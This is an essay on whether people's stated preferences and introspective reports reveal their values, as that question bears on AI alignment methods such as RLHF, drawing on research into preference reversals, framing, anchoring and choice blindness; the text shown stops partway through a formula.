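# Whether stated preferences and introspection reveal human values, and what deliberation or expert judgment could add

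## What would it take for people's answers to reveal their values?

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to get AI systems to act in accordance with human values. Researchers can't observe those values directly, so they ask people questions. They show people two replies from a chatbot and ask which is better, or ask them to score how harmful a request is, and then train systems on the answers. This method assumes that what people say when asked shows what they care about. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied that assumption for decades and have found many ways it fails. People give opinions on matters they have never thought about, and they change their answers when the wording of a question changes. One response is to give people more time, more information and other people to argue with. Another is to have a machine infer the values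 behind the inconsistent answers.

Sophie Bridgers and Charlie Steiner argued for these two responses in a short online exchange in 2024. Bridgers has a background in cognitive science and was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team (*Scalable Oversight*, 2024). She, Jain and colleagues had published a post for a group at the company on how people can keep supervising AI systems that become more capable than they are, with help from other AI systems. They wrote that people must stay involved, partly because humans are "definitionally more accurate than non-humans (including AI)" about human values. They also argued that values keep evolving, and that an AI is unlikely to figure out what people want in a completely new situation unless someone asks them.

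Steiner, who has written at length on how AI systems might learn values, objected in the comments. Steiner wrote that treating people's answers about their values as accurate by definition is convenient on easy problems but breaks down on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, and turning those answers into good choices can take quite sophisticated interpretation. Sometimes a person disagrees with her own answer when asked what she thinks of it. If people were always accurate about their values, this would be a paradox, because she would have to be right both times.

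Bridgers replied by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. Empirical accuracy is how well people report their values in a particular setting, given its time pressure, incentives and sample of respondents. Definitional accuracy means that something counts as a human value only if humans hold it, and an AI's action counts as aligned only if humans find it desirable. Suppose the city council surveys Ruth about how she would like to get to work. If she answers on her phone while late for a meeting, she may well tick a box that misrepresents what she cares about, which would make her empirically inaccurate. But if clean air is one of her values, that is because she cares about it, and no model of her could make it one. Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word for this second idea. She wrote that it would have been clearer to call humans the source of information about human values,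 even where that information is hard to get from them, and Steiner agreed.

The requirement they agree on is weaker than it sounds. Bridgers's version rules out an AI action if no human would endorse it "under the best case empirical conditions". Among eight billion people, someone will endorse almost anything, so the requirement excludes very little, and most people might still hate an action that meets it. What it does exclude depends almost entirely on the best-case conditions, which somebody has to specify.

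Bridgers and Steiner disagree about what to do about empirical inaccuracy. Bridgers would improve the conditions under which people answer. She would bring in experts from diverse cultural backgrounds, have people deliberate or negotiate, reward reflection over snap judgments, and use AI to counter biases and find common ground, rather than rely on introspection and preference judgments. She sketched how people might write a constitution for an AI this way. Steiner thought this was doomed as a first plan. He argued that people are inconsistent even in settings that most would call neutral, and that their conclusions shift with what they have happened to read and how the argument was framed, so it is unclear what a single scale of accuracy would measure. A person might also regard snap judgments as an important part of being human. Steiner would have an AI learn a notion of human values that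 is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. He added that a good enough AI could predict a committee's verdict without the committee meeting.

Both plans need something that neither Bridgers nor Steiner supplied in the exchange. Bridgers needs a way to tell whether deliberation makes people's answers more accurate or only different. Her team's experiments do not provide one. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that an AI assistant made human raters more accurate, although some forms of help led to over-reliance. But the raters were checking facts, where researchers can mark an answer right or wrong, and nobody can mark Ruth's answers about her values that way. Steiner needs a way to tell which inconsistencies an AI should smooth over. If Ruth favours the bicycle in May and the car in November, she could be fickle or responding sensibly to ice. In her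 last reply, Bridgers made the related point that someone has to check whether the AI has learned the right thing, and that checking takes human input of some kind.

### Values, preferences and ways of asking

A *value* is something a person treats as a reason for their choices in many situations. Ruth's values might include clean air, thrift, her health, and seeing her daughter before bedtime. A *preference* is narrower and usually shorter-lived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ruth prefers X to Y".

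Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it records only that one option ranks above another. Concepts such as health or beauty are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Suppose Ruth prefers cycling to driving, and her employer offers her a free electric car. If she cycled to save money, she will probably take the car. If she cycled for exercise, she will probably keep cycling. If she cycled to reduce air pollution, her choice is less clear. Her original ranking is the same in all three cases, so someone who knows only that ranking can't predict what she will do when her circumstances change.

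Ruth's tick on the council's form is a *stated preference*, what she says she prefers when asked. Suppose she ticks "bicycle", but the office car park's records show that she drives four days out of five. An observer who concludes from the records that she prefers driving has inferred a *revealed preference*. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy economists have largely not followed him. As Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), behaviour gives reliable information only about choices that people face in real life. If the road to Ruth's office has no cycle lane, her driving shows at most that she prefers the car to a dangerous ride, and we still don't know what she would do if the ride were safe.

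If someone asks Ruth why she ticked "bicycle", she has to use *introspection*, the attempt to report one's own mental states, including one's reasons for choosing. She says she did it for the climate, which may be true or may just be the most respectable explanation she can think of. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to express preferences or values, from the council's tick-box form to a weekend-long residents' meeting.

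Alignment researchers often skip these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The exact percentages deserve some caution. The sample probably leans towards preference methods, because the team drew it from papers that cite four well-known ones, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. Pairs of readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Even if the true share without a definition or description is a good deal lower, many papers on value alignment give no account of what values are.

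The dominant method in this line of work is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People first compare pairs of replies from a language model, or score single replies. Developers then fit a second model, the *reward model*, to those judgments so that it predicts which reply people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Suppose Ruth is one of the raters, and a user has asked the chatbot for the best way to get to work. One reply recommends a cycle route and the other a car park. Ruth clicks on the first. The data include her preference for that reply but not her reason for it.

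Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list what developers assume: that Ruth has a preference between the two replies, that the rating task captures it, and that combining many raters' answers recovers the true signal where the raters disagree. Ruth's click answers a question, so it is a stated preference, even though Smart and colleagues trace the method to the economics of revealed preference. Ouyang and colleagues, who applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 in 2022, wrote in a passage quoted by Smart and colleagues that the procedure had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. People also don't answer every question about their values reliably. If they did, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* noted in 2019, the only uncertainty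 left would be in the machine learning. The same essay predicted that some ways of asking would yield better answers than others because they would interact differently with human biases.

### Four tests of a real preference

People sometimes answer questions they have no opinion on, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such an answer is called a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, list four characteristics that genuine preferences tend to have, each of which suggests a test.

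A genuine preference lasts. If the council sends Ruth the same form in three months, and nothing relevant has happened to her, she should give much the same answer. Large changes for no reason suggest that she had no opinion to begin with. But something like a knee operation could give her a good reason to change her answer, so whoever applies the test has to know something about her life.

An answer that reveals someone's values should also stay the same when the question is reworded. "Cycling to work" and "leaving the car at home and going by bicycle" describe the same trip. If Ruth welcomes the first and rejects the second, she is probably responding to the wording, which brings to mind exercise in one case and giving something up in the other.

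Another test is whether people act on their stated preferences. Someone who prefers cycling should usually cycle when the day is dry, the road is safe and both vehicles are available. This test is the hardest to apply fairly, because someone who answered truthfully may still not cycle if there is no cycle lane. It is even harder to apply to AI feedback, because a rater who prefers one chatbot reply to another usually has no later occasion to act on that preference, which leaves no behaviour to compare with the rating.

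Finally, the answer should fit the person's related attitudes. If Ruth would really rather cycle, she will probably also favour spending on cycle lanes and worry about exhaust fumes outside her daughter's school. If her answer is unrelated to anything else she thinks, it is more likely that she came up with it just to fill in the form.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree. A rater who picks the same option in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, and developers may be justified in training on it. That seems right for Ruth too, since the council learns something about her if she chooses the bicycle most of the time under several wordings.

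The tests measure preferences, though, and a person's preferences can change while her values stay the same. Ruth wants cleaner air, but she also wants to see her daughter before bedtime, and the car gets her home sooner. She may tick a different box each month without caring any less about either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a graver example, the choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone facing that choice may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. If she has to answer anyway, her answer will probably be unstable, but not because she lacks values.

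### Why a real preference can still be a bad one

Even if Ruth passes every test, the council may still misunderstand her. She might read "best way to travel" as "fastest" each time she sees it, while the council meant "most pleasant". Her answers would then be perfectly consistent, but they would answer a different question from the one the council meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem among people who rate AI replies for helpfulness. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and consistency checks cannot detect the difference.

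Suppose the council also understands Ruth correctly. She likes to ride home without lights because she is certain that drivers can see her. She has said so for years, however the question is worded, and she does it every evening. The preference is real, and it may get her killed. She would also like the council to divert through traffic from her street to the next one, where the residents are poorer and complain less. That preference is just as stable, and it fits everything else she thinks about her neighbourhood.

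None of the four tests could catch either problem, because all of them compare Ruth's answer with other things she says and does. Whether a preference is wise depends on what will happen to her if she acts on it, and whether it is morally acceptable depends on what she owes to other people. Standard decision theory has the same limit. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent in certain ways but, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, does not restrict which preferences are acceptable. Looking at behaviour instead of answers does not help. Records of what people do can reflect entrenched discrimination, so an AI that matched revealed preferences perfectly could still act unethically or imprudently, as Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers who study well-being think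 that a person's good consists in satisfying just any preference she has, and those who keep preferences at the centre of their theories defend more refined versions of that view.

Bridgers's appeal to best-case conditions resembles this kind of refinement, since it gives authority to what people would endorse after reflection and with help. That looks promising for the bicycle lights, because Ruth may well change her mind if she sees the accident figures. The neighbours' street is a harder case, because Ruth may already know exactly what the traffic would do to the people who live there.

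## How much do answers change with the way a question is asked?

Psychologists and economists have often used small gambles to test whether people's preferences change when a question is asked differently, because a gamble has a known average payoff and people can play it for real money. Answers also change with the way a question is asked when the subject is public health, wildlife or politics, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

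### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet and a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays, and here the two are almost the same:

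- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

A cautious person might prefer the safe bet and a bolder person the long shot, but whichever bet someone prefers should also be worth more to that person. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

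The students chose the safe bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Researchers call the first pattern *preference reversal*. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. Those ratings were as high when they reversed as when they were consistent, so the students were probably not choosing at random between bets they liked equally.

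Carelessness can't explain the result either. Suppose each student truly prefers one bet, the safe one with probability *p*, and slips at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let *a* be the share of cases in which students favoured the safe bet both times (0.085) and *d* the share in which they favoured the long shot both times (0.459). Let *b* be the share in which they chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher (0.425), and *c* the share with the opposite mismatch (0.031). Then

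*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)),

which comes to about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) can never be more than 0.25, so no value of *p* fits.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. Someone pricing the long shot starts at $16, while someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this, because the possible losses predicted only which bet people chose and the prizes predicted only how they priced the bets.

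Finally, they tested 14 men individually, with real payments, a roulette wheel and three passes through every question. Eleven still reversed at least some of the time. The experimenter then tried to talk them out of it, and six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The experimenter described a money pump to the other five. Suppose Ruth says the long shot is worth $8 to her and the safe bet $4, but she would rather play the safe bet. A trader can sell her the long shot for $8, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. Ruth is now $4 poorer and has no bet. Three of the five then changed an answer. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings.

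In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic again found reversals, this time among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the finding was not a problem for economics, but their experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) confirmed it. People reversed about as often when they were paid according to their answers. All these researchers picked bets that were likely to produce reversals, so we can't infer from their percentages how often people contradict themselves in everyday decisions.

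### Descriptions, anchors and large numbers

People may understandably approach choosing and pricing differently, because they are different tasks. A *framing effect* is harder to excuse, because only the description of the options changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the students who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Other students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same, but 78% of this group chose the gamble.

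*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same effect at about half its original size. In an email reprinted in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024), Kahneman later wrote that people were "dumbfounded" when they saw that their own answers to the two versions conflicted, and had no compelling sense that either answer was closer to what they really preferred. He called this an informal observation, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

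An irrelevant number can also affect the price people name, an effect called *anchoring*. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers typically offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. The anchor changed the level of their prices but not the order, since they would still pay more for a better bottle of wine than for a worse one.

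Other researchers have found much weaker anchoring, or none. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, asked 200 people how much money they would want to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. They first considered an anchor price of 5p, 25p or £1.25, which had no significant effect on the amount they wanted. Tufano suspected that the question format was responsible, because Ariely and colleagues had asked people to come up with a number, whereas Tufano had them accept or reject each price on a list. If that is right, the council would get steadier answers by asking Ruth whether she would pay £5 for a cycle lane than by asking how much she would pay.

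The amount people say they would pay for a public good may barely change with how much of it is on offer. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to cover oil ponds in which migratory birds were drowning. Different groups heard that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Researchers call this *scope insensitivity*. People may have been pricing their distress at the thought of an oil-soaked bird, which is much the same however many birds there are. But as Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994, people also read in the survey that these numbers were much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Someone who noticed the percentages could reasonably have thought all three were small.

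Another problem is that nobody in that survey had to pay. *Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay when the money is real. Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 28 studies that had measured both. The median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, but the gap was far larger in some studies. Real money doesn't always change people's answers, though. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave private investors, professional investors and students four standard tasks that measure attitudes to risk, and found no significant difference between those who were paid according to their decisions and those who were not. People choosing between imaginary gambles have little reason to misreport, while people asked about saving birds from drowning can feel generous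 by naming a sum they won't have to pay.

### Three explanations for unstable answers

The political scientist Philip Converse suspected that many people who answer survey questions have no opinion on them. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues the answers were only weakly correlated. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart were about as closely related as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have weakened the relationship. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and that most of the others were giving non-attitudes, answers chosen more or less at random. Later work gave this idea some support. Ghafouri and colleagues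 note that the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when surveys add a "don't know" option.

Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could produce the same pattern among people with perfectly stable opinions. If someone misreads a question slightly differently each time, her answers will vary around her real view. They will vary as much after two years as after four, so Converse's correlations are consistent with both accounts.

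Suppose Ruth supports a charge for driving into the city centre when the council asks in March, but opposes it in June. She may have no opinion on the charge. If so, her answers would be random and have little to do with her views on traffic or taxes, and asking her more questions about the charge would only produce more random answers.

Or she may construct an opinion each time, based on whatever the form brings to mind. The March form mentioned exhaust fumes, and the June form mentioned household bills. If so, the council could predict which way each form would sway her, and she would probably say yes again if it sent her the March form a second time. Repeating a question in the same words may therefore fail to reveal that an answer was constructed, since people can construct the same answer every time.

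If instead Ruth has a settled view and the forms measured it badly, her errors should partly cancel out when the council averages her answers to several good questions. Practice should also help, and should lead her to the same view whatever route she takes.

In preference reversal and framing, people mostly seem to construct their preferences when asked. Their answers shift too consistently in one direction to be random choices or ordinary mistakes. But a person can both form an opinion on the spot and report it badly. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, timed people as they chose between bets and found that the choices involved in reversals took significantly longer than others. They explained their results by a combination of imprecise preferences and a tendency to overprice long shots.

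### Does experience uncover a stable preference?

Plott came to believe that psychologists were testing people too early. He set out his *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). People have coherent preferences, he argued, but make mistakes when they face an unfamiliar task. They "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice". With enough experience and incentive, their choices come to match their preferences. If Plott is right, surveys are unreliable mainly because people get only one attempt at an unfamiliar question, a problem researchers could fix.

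Some evidence supports him. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people bid in repeated auctions with immediate feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the lopsided pattern had gone. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined earlier experiments and found that when the payment scheme rewarded people for revealing their true preferences, a model of stable preferences plus random error fitted the data as well as any model could. This differs from what Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded from their own error model, and it suggests that badly designed incentives caused some of the inconsistency.

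The auction results have another possible explanation. Cox and Grether used auctions in which the market price is the second-lowest asking price, so the price people saw after each round was lower than what most of them had asked for. People who are unsure what a bet is worth may adjust their asking prices towards the price they have just seen, which would lower them. They would probably lower them most for the long shot, because its large prize makes them less sure what it is worth. The reversals would then fade even if nobody had learned anything about their own preferences.

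Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, removed this downward pull by setting the price at the middle offer. They ran six rounds with 175 people. In the first round of selling, 49 people chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and 10 did the opposite. By the sixth round the numbers were 42 and 19, so the pattern was less lopsided, but total reversals had gone from 59 to 61. When people were buying instead of selling, almost nothing changed. Experience did narrow the usual gap between what people demand to give up a bet and what they would pay to get it. By the sixth round, that gap was no longer significant in the market prices.

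Tufano's vinegar experiment is even harder to reconcile with Plott. Tufano randomly assigned people to 32 small markets, where they named their price for drinking vinegar six times and saw the market price after each round. Everyone had tasted the drink and nobody could resell it, so they could learn nothing from the market price about how much they would dislike drinking it. If practice had revealed what each person really wanted, average prices should have ended up similar across markets. Instead, people's prices moved towards those of others in their market, and the markets moved apart. The market a person was in accounted for 17% of the variation in prices in the first round and 57% by the sixth. But most people have no settled price for drinking vinegar, and their prices might drift less for something they buy every week.

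In *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005), Braga and Starmer distinguish learning how a market works from learning what one values, since someone can get better at bidding without learning anything about her own tastes. Experience with the bets themselves seems to help a little. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they answered. This reduced the usual reversals, but they were still more common than the opposite kind.

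Sugden recounts a more basic objection that Kahneman made to Plott. Plott wanted economics to explain considered choices and psychology to explain the errors. Kahneman thought this was like studying accurate eyesight and optical illusions as separate subjects. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly at other times. Pricing a bet by starting from the prize may likewise be a rough method that works well enough outside experiments designed to expose its errors. On this view, removing the biases would not leave a separate, unbiased process that produces the true preference.

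### Can surveys put a price on a public good?

Governments sometimes use *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something no one sells, such as cleaner air or the survival of a species. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), the economist Jerry Hausman argued that decades of work had not solved the method's main problems, including hypothetical bias and scope insensitivity. He proposed a demanding test, in which the amount people would pay for one improvement, plus the amount they would pay for a second once they had the first, should equal the amount other people would pay for both together. He thought that surveys generally failed this test and that policymakers would do better without the survey figures.

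Richard Carson replied in the same journal with *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative When Prices Aren't Available*. He argued that most studies that test for scope find that people would pay more for a larger amount of a good, and that critics generalise from badly designed surveys. If policymakers have no figure for what people would pay to protect a wetland, they may in effect treat it as worth nothing.

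Carson seems right that the bird survey is a poor guide to what a careful survey can do. But a survey can pass his test by finding that people would pay more to save more birds, and still get the amount badly wrong. If people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $95 to save 200,000, it is hard to believe that both figures measure what the birds are worth to them. Carson can also point out that people reversed their preferences even in auctions where their answers could win or lose them real money. That makes surveys look less bad by comparison, but it also gives us less reason to treat market prices as a record of settled preferences.

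### Which questions give dependable answers?

People's answers are steadier when the question is about broad priorities. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed surveys that measure how much importance people give to about ten general values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, with several questions for each. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which reviews research on how preferences form, describes such abstract values as relatively persistent, unlike wants that change with hunger, stress or the wording of a question. In *Stability and Change of Basic Personal Values in Early Adulthood* (2016), Michele Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed young adults for eight years. Those who gave a value more importance than their peers did at the start tended to do so at the end. But the values were not fixed, and *Constructive Alignment* also cites evidence that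 people's priorities shift as they age.

Some of this stability comes from how the surveys work. Averaging several questions cancels some of the error, as Achen's account would predict, and nobody has to value benevolence in money or give anything up for it. A person could also describe herself in the same flattering way for eight years. But if people had no values, or invented them for each questionnaire, it would be odd for their answers to agree so well after so long.

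Specific questions can work too, if people know the options well and one is clearly better for them. The order in which people rank options is usually more reliable than the amounts they name. Ariely's students would pay more for the better wine even when an arbitrary number had influenced their prices. But rankings can also reverse, so anyone who needs a dependable one should get it in more than one way and see whether it holds. In the last selling round of the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of people showed no reversal. Asking people to choose is not a neutral method either. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* describes experiments in which context affected people's choices more than it affected the prices they named.

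Answers are least dependable when people put a number on something they have never bought, or trade off things they have never had to compare. Many questions that matter for policy are like this, as are some of the judgments that AI developers collect from raters. Ruth will probably still say in three years that she cares about clean air and her family. But the council wants to know how many minutes with her daughter she would give up each evening for cleaner air, which she may never have thought about before receiving the form.

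## Do people know why they choose and what they will want?

Suppose Ruth ticks "bicycle" every time the council asks, however it words the form, and a researcher asks her about it. Ruth says that she chose the bicycle because of the climate, that she cares about clean air, and that she would enjoy the ride. The first claim is about what caused her to tick the box, the second is about an attitude she has now, and the third is a forecast. She could easily be right about one and wrong about another. She may have ticked "bicycle" because it was the last option on the list but still care about clean air, or she might care about clean air but end up hating the ride.

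Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they choose as they do, but someone who can't explain a choice may still know what she cares about.

### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

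In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which the psychologists meant to prompt the brand name Tide when the students later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the average share of students who gave the intended word from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

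People also named causes that had made no difference. In a third experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students found the scene about equally moving with or without it, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. The others saw the description afterwards and predicted it would have had nearly the same effect on them as the first group reported.

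The students who had not read the description knew as much about its effect as those who had, which is the best support for Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They argued that when people are asked why they made a choice, they work out what would plausibly cause someone to choose that way, as an outsider would, rather than finding the cause by introspection. On this view, people are right about their reasons only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

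Critics have challenged the experiments on several grounds. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question whether position caused anyone's choice of stockings. Shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right, switching to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the last. They would then have ended up with the rightmost pair without caring about position, and could honestly deny that it mattered. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar. If shoppers did choose this way, they were less confused than they seemed, although anyone who said the last pair was better made was still wrong.

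Another problem is that group averages can show that some students overlooked a cause, but not which ones. If 10% of students would have given the target word anyway and 20% did, then about half of those who gave it didn't need the word pair. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been the whole truth.

Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They did not claim that people could never report their mental processes accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says she wanted the best quality is probably right about that. She is wrong about why she chose the fourth pair, because the pairs were identical and nothing she valued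 in a stocking could have explained her choice.

### Swapped faces and swapped opinions

People show *choice blindness* when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another option. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately 13% of the time. Including cases where people said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, they detected only about a quarter of the swaps. The rate was higher, at 36%, when people could take as long as they liked to choose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about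 telling more than we can know*, repeated the experiment with 80 people and found a similar overall detection rate.

Some people justified their choice with features that only the swapped face had, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Their explanations were about as certain, specific and emotional as those for faces that had not been swapped. Johansson and colleagues concluded that people's ordinary explanations are also reconstructions. That may be right, but the explanations could also sound alike because people in both cases were looking at a photograph and described what was attractive about it.

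Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies in Sweden, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the first page over, a paper slip came off it and exposed altered statements underneath. When they turned back to discuss three of their answers, two of the statements meant the opposite of what they had rated, but their ratings were unchanged.

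Participants corrected 47% of these reversals, mostly on the spot and usually by saying that they must have misread the question, but 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Participants were more likely to notice a reversal if they had rated the statement strongly, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had answered 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

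Unlike the stocking study, these results bear on whether people know their present attitudes. One explanation is that people who defended a reversed answer had no real attitude, though Hall and colleagues were reluctant to say this about half the population and the country's most prominent moral issues. Another is that people trusted the form. The experimenter also summed up each answer aloud ("so you do agree that…"), which may have encouraged people to go along with it, although the researchers tried to make it easy to correct a mistake.

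I think the more likely explanation is that many people care about things on both sides of these questions, as Ruth does about the charge for driving into the city centre, and can sincerely argue for either side. If the council swapped her answer and she defended the new one, the council would have good reason to doubt her position on the charge, but less reason to doubt that she cares about the air.

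Defending a swapped answer can also change what people think later. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which extends choice blindness to people who compare chatbot replies, cites evidence that swapped faces affected people's later choices between faces. Hall and colleagues did not follow up the people in the park. However, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of people's answers about political issues and asked about the same issues again a week later. People's attitudes had moved towards the reversed answers, and considerably further among those who had given arguments for those answers than among those who had only confirmed them. So researchers who ask people to justify an opinion may strengthen or even create it.

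### Can people do better with help?

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people miss the swaps because nobody has helped them remember what they did. They repeated the face experiment with 30 students, but for one of the three swaps they put the photograph face down and interviewed the student before showing it again. The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment of choosing and describe what she looked at first, how she looked at it and what happened next. The interviewer never asked "why", and steered the student back whenever she began to generalise or justify herself. These interviews took 17 to 45 minutes.

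Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after an interview and 16 of 48 without one. These totals include students who mentioned a problem only later, some of them after hearing about the trick. Students spotted the swap as soon as they saw the photograph in 8 of the 25 interview trials and 5 of the 48 others. The interviewers also knew which photographs they had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues replied that the interviewers never suggested anything about the faces, and that anyone could check the transcripts. But an interviewer who knows about the swap could give it away without mentioning a face.

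If the effect is real, it shows that people can often remember which face they chose, even after half an hour, when someone prompts them to try. This weakens the claim that choice blindness reveals a missing memory. Petitmengin and colleagues go further and argue that, since the students remembered the moment accurately, their descriptions of how they chose are probably accurate too. I don't think that follows. A student can remember that she picked the woman with short hair and still be wrong that the hair was what attracted her.

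Checking that would require an independent measure of what influenced her. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, came closer to having one. They had people choose between two homes to rent, 100 times over. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size and the amount of traffic nearby. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each feature a weight *w* according to how much it matters to her. If *x* is how well a home does on a feature, its overall value is

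*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉,

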